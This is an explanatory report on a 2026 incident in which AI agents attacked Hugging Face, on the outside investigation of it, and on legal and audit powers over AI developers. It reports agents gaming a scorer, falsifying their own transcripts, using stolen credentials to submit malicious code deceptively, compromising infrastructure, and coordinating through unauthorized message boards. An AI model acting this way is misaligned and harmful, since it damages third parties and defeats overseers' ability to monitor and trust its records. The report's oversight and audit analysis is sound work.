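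Outsiders could hardly have discovered this motive. Hugging Face's own forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 actions by the attackers, but only OpenAI held the records that showed the agents' reasons. An AI model reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

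### How the evidence grew over three visits

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. It invited the investigators back twice because their drafts described gaps in the data.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | Message board records | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | about 80, later about 280 | about 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | too uncertain for confident conclusions |
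| August 5–6 | about 285 | all 1.2 million entries | most of the relevant transcripts turned out to be missing |
| August 15–16 | about 1,300 | all 1.2 million entries | nearly complete for this message board |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, which is why they amount to only about 70,000 messages and files.

On August 3, between the first two visits, the investigators sent OpenAI a list of broader records that would make them more confident they had seen everything relevant. They offered to go ahead without these records if the report could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the records would have taken substantial extra time.

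To measure the gap in the transcripts, the investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three of these. They wrote in their next draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the exercise on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then assembled a much larger set of transcripts using a simple search like one the investigators had proposed. The prospect of a published report stating that limitation probably gave OpenAI a reason to do the extra work.

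On the third visit, the investigators ran the test again and matched 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the new set. The true gap could still be nearly 5%, but the result is good evidence that few authors were missing. This is a rare example of an outside evaluator testing whether a developer's records are complete. The test worked because the message board was a separate record to compare with the transcripts.

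However, the test only covers agents that used that board. OpenAI had selected the new transcripts by searching for mentions of the board, so both the search and the test could have missed an agent that took part in the attack without using it. The investigators knew that agents had also shared information elsewhere, but their scans suggested that this was a small minority of the communication.

The extra visits changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence in them. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and the investigators at first thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They realized only after the first visit, from fuller transcripts, that it usually referred to a single agent, which had sent hundreds of assignments to others. On the third visit, they also learned that agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

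The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Several said that the models involved had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. Another pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted instructions from each other so readily. The agreed scope of the investigation prevented the investigators from following up these leads.

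The investigators could also check the transcripts only while they were in the building. They edited much of the report after leaving and had to mark some anecdotes as uncertain. In one case, they could not confirm whether an agent had carried out a risky experiment it had agreed to run.

### Matters out of scope

In late July, METR had described what independent researchers would need to thoroughly investigate an incident like this one. The Decoder's summary of those requests can be compared with what METR and Redwood received.

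| METR's request | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| See complete transcripts | a bit over 90% of activity on the main message board |
| Interview staff | conversations with nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar behavior | none, since the origin of the behavior was out of scope |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | six days on site |

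OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and that even its own researchers could not use it. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody outside the company could rerun the model to test, for example, whether it would still have joined the attack if its problems had been solvable.

The agreement also excluded similar episodes during training, which had begun in May, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13. The investigators could not assess the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They therefore explained in detail what the agents did, but not why OpenAI took so long to notice. OpenAI covered that in its own 37-page report, published the same day, and admitted that some early signs could have prompted a faster response. The investigators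 did not see that report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreement's scope.

Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) soon raised some of the excluded questions. In a letter dated September 9, it asked OpenAI when the company had learned that its agents might be using other websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. The office cited researchers who suggested that OpenAI had known by June that the agents had hijacked a German website. It also asked what role the board's safety committee had played in overseeing the work with independent auditors.

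### Facts that rested on OpenAI's word

The investigators could request data but could not retrieve it themselves from OpenAI's systems, so they had to trust the company on several points. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. It also attested that it had erased an earlier message board on July 6, and that nothing critical to the incident had happened between June 26 and July 6. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6, so they could do little to check this.

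The investigators noticed no signs of redaction, and OpenAI supplied data that made the incident look worse, which is some evidence of good faith. An inspector who could copy records directly from the company's systems would not have needed that evidence.

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspected that an outside process had shut them down, but did not identify it. Asking an engineer or checking a system log could presumably have revealed the cause, which would help show whether the attack slowed down by luck.

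### Records that the agents falsified

The agents had altered OpenAI's records, so the company could give inspectors everything it had in good faith and still give them false information. Inspectors usually worry that the company itself has altered its records.

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that misrepresented what an agent had done. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to make improper answers look legitimate to the scorer, and the investigators saw no agent reason about altering its transcript in order to deceive people. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

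These falsifications probably did little damage to the main findings. The transcripts still contained the agents' reasoning, which often described the tampering, and the investigators could compare the transcripts with the message board. But the number of altered transcripts is likely higher than 96, because the search missed some known cases, and skillful tampering would be the hardest to find. Wijk and colleagues argue that if any agent had erased all evidence of its tampering, they would expect to see some half-successful attempts too, and they saw none. That argument is reasonable, but it assumes they could have recognized such attempts.

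The message board had a similar weakness. By July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the board's contents, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages significantly, since they saw little reason for agents to do so and had seen them try and fail to delete messages. But they could not rule it out, because they had no transcripts from those last few days.

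Automatic logs are useful to an inspector because employees cannot easily change them, but that advantage disappears if a model can change the logs of its own activity. Earlier inspections offer no close parallel to this problem. A developer could reduce the risk by sending a copy of each log entry to a separate system that agents cannot reach, and an inspector could test this by asking a model to try to alter the copy.

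### Relying on a model that took part in the attack

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or parts of words, too long for three people to read in six days. The three gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, too many to check properly, and some of their analyses contained serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

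In a more worrying error, an analysis agent summarized an episode in which another agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, but never made clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators later asked a second analysis agent to review the behavior, it suggested that the first might have made it sound too concerning. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

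The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. This matters most for one of their more reassuring findings, that the agents rarely tried to hide their actions from people. That finding came largely from the model's searches, and an earlier search for deception had missed the falsified records. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and their own unfinished monitoring had found nothing notable. The finding deserves less confidence than the number of agents on the message board, which a simple text search could establish.

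*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor column, uses the investigation to argue that people can't use AI to protect themselves from rogue AI. That seems too sweeping, because GPT-5.6 Sol helped uncover the falsified transcripts, and the investigators say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time without AI. But they did not know how often the model missed or softened evidence of misbehavior.

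Future investigators could get one by planting examples of deception in the transcripts. They could also give the same transcripts to a model from another developer, which would be less likely to share the first model's blind spots. OpenAI might refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor, but investigators could run a model with downloadable weights on OpenAI's computers.

### Criticism of the terms

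Critics said the team was far too small and the scope too narrow. Some also objected to calling the investigation independent when OpenAI could redact the report, paid for the computing and would decide whether to invite the same people next time. They wanted something closer to the NTSB, which can investigate Boeing without the company's invitation.

The investigators partly conceded the point about independence. They wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. These concerns affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. They also thought OpenAI had set an excellent precedent by bringing them in early and answering their questions openly.

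Their concern is legitimate. If OpenAI had expected a hostile report, it could have refused access, and the public would have had only the company's account. But readers cannot tell which decisions the concern affected, and an evaluator who worries about being invited back may soften a criticism without realizing it.

Any softening of the report seems to have been limited, since it describes a far larger and more organized attack than the first accounts did and lists its own weaknesses at length. The investigators also did not play down the incident afterwards; Cotra called it a major warning shot in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence. The narrow scope is probably the more serious problem, because even full editorial independence would not have let the investigators answer questions they had agreed not to ask.

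### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On October 1, five weeks after the report came out, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

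OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear company policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company insisted the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

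The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that it had given her this access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. He had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the researchers' joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

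In the letter, the three denied leaking to a news site concerns about monitoring one of OpenAI's models, and denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did let in outside assessors in November, though not all of them seem free to talk to employees.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not said which rules the researchers broke, and the researchers have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal. Both accounts could also be partly true. An employee might have a duty to help an evaluator and still share something that company policy protects, especially if nobody had written down what could be shared.

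Whatever the truth of the case, another employee who saw METR's main contact escorted out of the building could reasonably decide to answer an evaluator's questions as narrowly as possible. The evaluator would have the same formal access but would learn less, and might not notice, because an employee who is withholding information can look just like one who has nothing to add. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, METR learned important things because staff were forthcoming.

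Legal protection for whistleblowers would help some employees, but those who speak to evaluators as part of their job also need to know in advance what they may say. A developer could put these permissions in writing before an assessment begins and let the evaluator publish them. It could also agree to promptly tell the evaluator if it dismisses or reassigns anyone who worked with the evaluator, and let the evaluator make that public.

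## What the law lets governments demand from AI developers

METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission, so they could investigate only the seven questions it had agreed to. A government with the right statute can investigate without the developer's permission. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand a developer's documents, source code and model weights, and to fine a developer that refuses. American state laws mostly require developers to write and submit reports.

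### European powers over models

The EU's AI Act places extra safety duties on the most capable general-purpose models. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for developers' staff, explain that these duties bind any company that used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models. Before August 2, 2026, it could only deal with developers informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

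*Article 91* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, lets officials demand the documentation that the Act requires and any other information they need to assess compliance. The company's authorized representatives or lawyers supply the answers, and the company is responsible if these are incomplete or misleading. Officials therefore receive a prepared reply and cannot choose which engineer gives it.

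Under Article 92, the AI Office can examine the model itself. To check compliance, it must first have found the company's documents insufficient, but it can investigate a systemic risk without that step. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model's API or source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for the model's weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. They may also ask for every level of access the developer gives its own employees. They can make the developer switch off any logging of their queries, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute can only request this.

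No outside evaluator described so far had a right to all of this. But this right covers access to the model, and many safety claims are about the company that develops it. To find out whether staff had reviewed last month's monitoring alerts, an official would probably have to request the records under Article 91 and trust the company to send all of them.

If officials find a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission order a remedy. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer broke the rules, a much lower standard than the near-certainty the NRC seemed to want before closing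 Davis-Besse.

*Article 101*, on the Commission's website, sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine developers that break the rules, refuse access or supply misleading information. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Even if officials had only a 20% chance of detecting a violation, the expected fine could be as high as €120 million, far more than most precautions cost.

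A developer also has less control over what becomes public than Anthropic and OpenAI had over METR's reports. It can mark information as confidential during formal proceedings, but the Commission decides whether to accept the claim and can disclose even a genuine business secret for an overriding reason. The developer gets at least a week's notice.

### The code of practice

The Act states the safety duties in general terms, and a code of practice explains how developers can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Kodama and Chen report that Meta declined, so it must show in some other way that it complies, and companies in that position can expect more requests for information and access.

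Signatories to the code agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their new models. The code recommends giving these evaluators at least 20 business days before release, along with enough staff, computing power and documentation. Where security allows, they may also receive the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards.

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This exception avoids unnecessary evaluations of minor updates. But if regulators let the developer decide whether a model qualifies, they will depend on the developer much as the FAA depended on Boeing to say which changes to the 737 were significant.

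### Whether officials can enter a developer's offices

*Article 75a* of the Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, lets EU officials who suspect a violation enter a company's premises in the EU, which Articles 91 to 93 do not. Once inside, they can copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, they can get help from the police, and the AI Office can impose daily penalties until the company complies. Some countries require a court's permission first. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a set of amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026, added this article, and the inspection powers have applied since August 2.

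These powers are close to those of a bank examiner or nuclear inspector, but they apply to AI systems, the products people use, and not to the models inside them. *Article 75*, in the European Commission's text, puts the AI Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own model, with some exceptions. ChatGPT appears to be such a system. The safety duties for the most capable models come under Articles 91 to 93 instead.

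The rules officials can currently enforce on such products also have little to do with catastrophic risk. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, enforcement since August has covered transparency rules and banned practices such as harmful manipulation. Officials could therefore search a developer's office in Dublin over a manipulative chatbot, but not over a dishonest test of whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

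Officials might learn something about a model while lawfully inspecting a product. They can examine relevant data on any medium, and they may use what they collect for the purposes of the whole Act. But a developer would surely challenge a search of its chatbot business if the real aim was to investigate its training runs. The power also applies only within the EU, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all headquartered in California.

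### The first European requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of the most capable models received additional questions about their safety duties.

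In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, announced that the Commission had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had found the documents the companies volunteered about the summer's break-ins insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It has since asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). It also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

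All of these requests were for documents. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three research and advocacy groups and several researchers urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They noted that developers' most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, for example by verifying how much computing power a company used and what its tests found.

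Officials can reasonably begin with questions, since they need to know what to look for before they can sensibly examine a model. But a developer could answer every question honestly and still leave out an incident it had missed. In early July, Anthropic would have left out the January break-in for this reason.

### Models that never reach the market

It is also unclear whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes from a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The doubt probably arises because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. An unreleased research model ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

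The Commission can reasonably reply that a developer of a released model has to assess and reduce the model's risks, and that how the company tests and contains its models is relevant to that. But this argument is stronger for a model the developer plans to sell than for one that only its staff will ever use. The emergency power to keep a model off the market would not stop a developer from using it internally.

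Developers increasingly use their newest models for work before releasing them, so if the narrow reading is right, Europe's strongest access powers begin to apply only after much of the risk has arisen.

### California's reports

California's SB 53 directly addresses developers' internal use of their models. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, secure their models' weights and work with outsiders.

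Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. This gives the state regular information about unreleased models, but only through the company's summary of its own assessment. Like Anthropic's public report in August, a summary could be technically true and still understate how much AI was speeding up research.

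Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the attack on Hugging Face did not count as such an incident, because the definition is limited to death, injury and catastrophic risk caused by a model's behavior outside an evaluation.

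In Europe, the code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. Nobody was hurt, and the agents started out in a test, but the incident was still one of the most informative warnings regulators have had. California's definition seems too narrow for a law meant to give early warning.

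The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Considering only the fine, a developer would save money by skipping a $3 million precaution, even if it were certain to be caught, unless the state could prove several violations. Bad publicity and lost customers might well deter a developer more than the fine.

Making a company's framework binding also inadvertently gives the company a reason to promise less. Committing to review every alert within an hour carries far more legal risk than committing to "appropriate review".

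None of the provisions that Kodama and Chen describe lets California officials test a model, read source code or visit an office. Officials can compare a developer's reports with each other and with public information, but have little else to check them against.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As Kodama and Chen described it in January 2026, it is much like California's law but requires a more detailed framework, which may make developers' promises less vague. It also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. If its definition of an incident is as narrow as California's, the shorter deadline would not have led to a report about Hugging Face.

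Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits. Under SB 315, a large developer must publish a framework and "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of its compliance with that part of the law, according to the text that Charnock and colleagues quote.

An audit like this can establish whether procedures exist and whether staff followed them, but it does not have to test whether the procedures work. The developer also chooses the auditor, as plants in Gujarat did. Illinois could reduce that problem cheaply with random back-checks.

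### Employees who talk to outsiders

Whistleblowers can tell officials what a company's reports leave out. In California, employees who assess or manage risk can report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, and their employer may not punish them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. A broader law protects all employees in the state who report a suspected violation to a government agency or to a responsible person at the company. Large developers must also let risk staff raise concerns anonymously and update them monthly on what the company has done in response.

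Private evaluators do not appear on either list of protected recipients. An OpenAI employee who told METR about a weakness in the company's monitoring would seem to lack the protection they would have if they told the attorney general. Most useful conversations with evaluators would also fall short of the legal threshold for protection. For example, an engineer who mentions that nobody has connected one team's computers to the monitor may not suspect any crime or catastrophe. Legislators could partly fix this by protecting employees who give honest answers to auditors that the law requires companies to admit.

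European protection for whistleblowers is similar. Signatories of the code promise not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have also had enforceable protection, and the AI Office has opened a channel for their reports. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California under American contracts, so they would have only the company's promise not to retaliate.

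### Subpoenas under an older law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents from AI developers without a new AI law, because it has long had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

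The FTC's power to compel testimony is valuable because the EU's powers over models don't let officials question a particular employee. An executive answering follow-up questions will find it harder to stay vague than a lawyer drafting a written reply. But the FTC has to connect its questions to consumer protection. A company that advertised a safeguard it knew was broken may have deceived its customers. It would be harder to accuse a company that said nothing about the agents its own staff use, even if those agents were more dangerous.

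Federal lawmakers have proposed more specific powers. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal legislation would require audits of frontier developers. Congress would have to pass bills such as the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, before officials could use the powers in them.

Britain relies on agreements with developers, although its AI Security Institute probably has more experience testing frontier models than any regulator. Business Quarter reported in December that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted countries to agree on principles before Britain passed its own AI law.

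### Whether the inspectors can do the work

A regulator that can demand model weights still needs staff who can examine them. The Digital Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. It can also recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but only after it has found a violation, so it needs other funding to pay staff until then.

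California's reports go to an agency that mostly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Its staff may be good at responding to emergencies, but a quarterly summary of risks from internal AI use will rarely look like one. Staff without the right training could see a warning and fail to recognize it, as happened at Davis-Besse, so the agency needs someone who can tell which statements in a summary are cause for alarm.

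Regulators also need computing power and enough time with a model. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model's internals it could see.

Access to the model's internals mattered most in a task where the auditor had to catch a developer that had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different input. In another task, where the auditor had to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access did. When the auditors looked for lies told by four language models, seeing a single internal layer gave most of the benefit of access. More access did not always help them recognize kinds of lies they had not seen in training.

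The first two experiments used small models the researchers built themselves, so the exact trade-offs probably don't apply to frontier AI. But the experiments do suggest that depth of access is a poor measure of a regulator's strength. The swapped answers are a good argument for the EU's right to examine weights and hosting systems, because a tester who can only send questions over the internet has to trust that the answers came from the right model.

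The AI Office can hire outside experts to make up for a lack of staff. But when it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The evaluators with the most relevant experience have worked inside Anthropic or OpenAI under such contracts. The rule does not automatically exclude them, and applying it too strictly would be a mistake, because an independent expert who has never seen a developer's systems might miss almost everything.

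### Political independence

Governments, like companies, can interfere with inspectors. The American testing center, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News carried the story as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

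An elected government has good reasons to want to know what its experts are finding, especially if a model could threaten national security. The informality of the contact is more worrying than the contact, because if a White House official asked the center to delay an unwelcome result or to look harder at a company the president disliked, there might be no record of it, just as there was no record of the NRC's key meetings about Davis-Besse.

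The report does not show that anyone changed a test result. But developers give the center access voluntarily, and they will be less willing if they think their secrets or weaknesses could be used against them politically. The public would also have less reason to believe a favorable result for a company with friends in the White House. Publishing the center's methods in advance and keeping a record of its contacts with the White House would make interference easier to detect.

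### Receiving paper and looking directly

The table separates what officials can require a company to send them from what they can examine for themselves, as of early December 2026.

| Law | Status | What officials can receive | What officials can examine themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | enforceable since August 2, 2026 | documents and any information needed to assess compliance | models, weights, source code and hosting systems, but not premises |
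| EU AI Act, rules for a developer's own AI products | inspection powers since August 2, 2026; main high-risk rules postponed | documents, data and explanations | premises in the EU, records and staff |
| California, SB 53 | in force | frameworks, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | nothing under the provisions above |
| New York, RAISE Act | takes effect January 1, 2027 | more detailed frameworks, faster incident reports | otherwise similar to California |
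| Illinois, SB 315 | enacted | frameworks | a private auditor checks compliance each year |
| US consumer protection law | in force; FTC investigation under way | subpoenaed documents | executives, through compulsory testimony |
| United Kingdom | no dedicated AI law | what developers agree to share | models, by agreement |

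## Proposals to place inspectors inside AI companies

No law yet places inspectors inside frontier AI developers. Evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies' chief executives promised in September 2026 to let them in.

### What the companies promised

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the first promise to admit outside evaluators, under an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues report that he made this commitment regardless of what competitors did, and called the evaluators key to verifying that developers follow their own stated safety practices. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but committed their companies to nothing.

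The promises also covered publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). But in mid-September neither company would say which evaluators it would admit, how many, when, or what they could see and publish, according to *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch story.

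Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Going by that description, a company could keep its pledge by hiring a firm to test a finished model from outside, so the accord seems to require much less than Amodei and Altman promised.

By October 15, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic was also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked. At OpenAI, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the company's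 internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities, which METR announced on October 22.

### GovAI's embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues published their plan for such access on September 21 through GovAI, a research nonprofit. They want evaluators to work in the developer's offices, partly for security, because a developer can show them material there that it would not send over the internet. Evaluators who sit near the staff can also ask about something odd as soon as they notice it.

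The paper breaks the design of an assessment into seven questions and recommends an answer to each.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | monitoring of internal agents; agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | at least all three |
| How do they gather information? | systems, staff, documents | all three, with the same access as employees doing similar work |
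| How long does it last? | fixed, flexible or continuous | continuous |
| When does it happen? | when the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | access rights, security rules, independence, legal protections | all agreed in advance |
| What do evaluators publish? | anything from nothing to a detailed report | a detailed report at least every quarter |
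| Who hears about serious problems? | nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | a named senior employee, then the board, and eventually government |

Equal access is a good standard because an evaluator can test it by asking an employee who does similar work what they can open. The developer would also have to give a specific reason for refusing any further request. But an evaluator with equal access would have the same gaps as employees. Anthropic's staff did not learn until August about the January break-in by one of its models, so an evaluator with the same access in July could have missed it too.

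Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments so that evaluators can track changes and check whether fixes keep working, and would accept periodic reviews only as a stopgap. The case for continuous work is strong, because METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report took two months and Anthropic produced a newer model in that time. A permanent team also has less need for surprise visits, because a company would find it much harder to stage good behavior for a year than for a week.

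The plan is weaker on what happens after a bad finding. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and the company would publish which recommendations it would adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of that company's directors. The worst cases would go to a government only later, as the practice matures. Until then, an evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company's leaders and the public but cannot force the company to stop.

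### Audits with stated levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed a broader scheme in January 2026. Their auditors would examine misuse of AI, unintended AI behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would check a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law, and industry best practice. GovAI's plan concentrates on risks from internal use, though GovAI wants it to expand.

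Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the second level, the auditor sees more non-public information than at the first, takes less on trust and assesses the whole company instead of mainly one system. Publishing the level would stop a company from presenting a weak audit as a strong one. But the levels only describe how an auditor worked, so a reader still wouldn't know how often such an audit catches a serious problem.

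The auditor would also list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and a conclusion would lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stopped being true. For example, a judgment that a coding agent was safe would lapse when someone gave the agent new permissions. Boeing's safety assessment, by contrast, stayed in force after engineers had changed the software.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose financial ties and use standard contracts, so that a developer could not shop around for a lenient auditor. They would also require a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors, in either direction.

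### Continuous supervision, as in banking

Peter Wills has argued that governments should supervise AI developers the way they supervise banks. A supervisor has broad rights to information and wide discretion over how to use them, and can, for example, demand almost any document, attend internal meetings, question staff, and decide from the answers where to look next. Wills would also let supervisors prohibit, delay, modify or undo the release of a frontier model.

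Supervisors of large banks combine routine monitoring with deeper examinations. They receive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and they meet regularly with managers, whom they can ask how they became comfortable with a particular decision. Occasionally they examine one subject in depth, especially if they suspect that the routine information was inadequate. At an AI developer, the routine information might include a feed from the company's monitoring systems, and in a deeper examination supervisors might repeat a safety test that had produced a surprising result.

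Only about three to six American companies work at the frontier, so placing inspectors inside them would cost less than in an industry with thousands of firms. If each company had a team of 20, as the largest American banks did in 2014, the government would need at most 120 inspectors. At $500,000 per person, they would cost up to $60 million a year. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $2 billion in evaluation over five years, or $400 million a year if they spread it evenly. The government could recover its costs through fees, as bank regulators commonly do.

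Bank supervisors can use agreed measures of risk, and nuclear inspectors can use estimates of how likely core damage is. No equivalent exists for AI. Supporters of supervision think this strengthens their case because a supervisor with discretion can adapt, and they are probably right that fixed rules would become outdated. But discretion also allowed Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors to delay action, and an AI supervisor without an agreed measure would find it even harder to justify acting early.

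Supervisors would also depend on the company to collect and summarize information, because a team of 20 could not read it all. Some supporters would exclude training algorithms from routine supervision, since they consider them commercially sensitive and unlikely to matter. This seems a mistake, because inspectors may need information about those algorithms to judge how much AI is speeding up research.

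### Private auditors and public ones

Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private firms and nonprofits because they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise or move quickly enough. A separate nonprofit would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards. They modeled this nonprofit on the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies.

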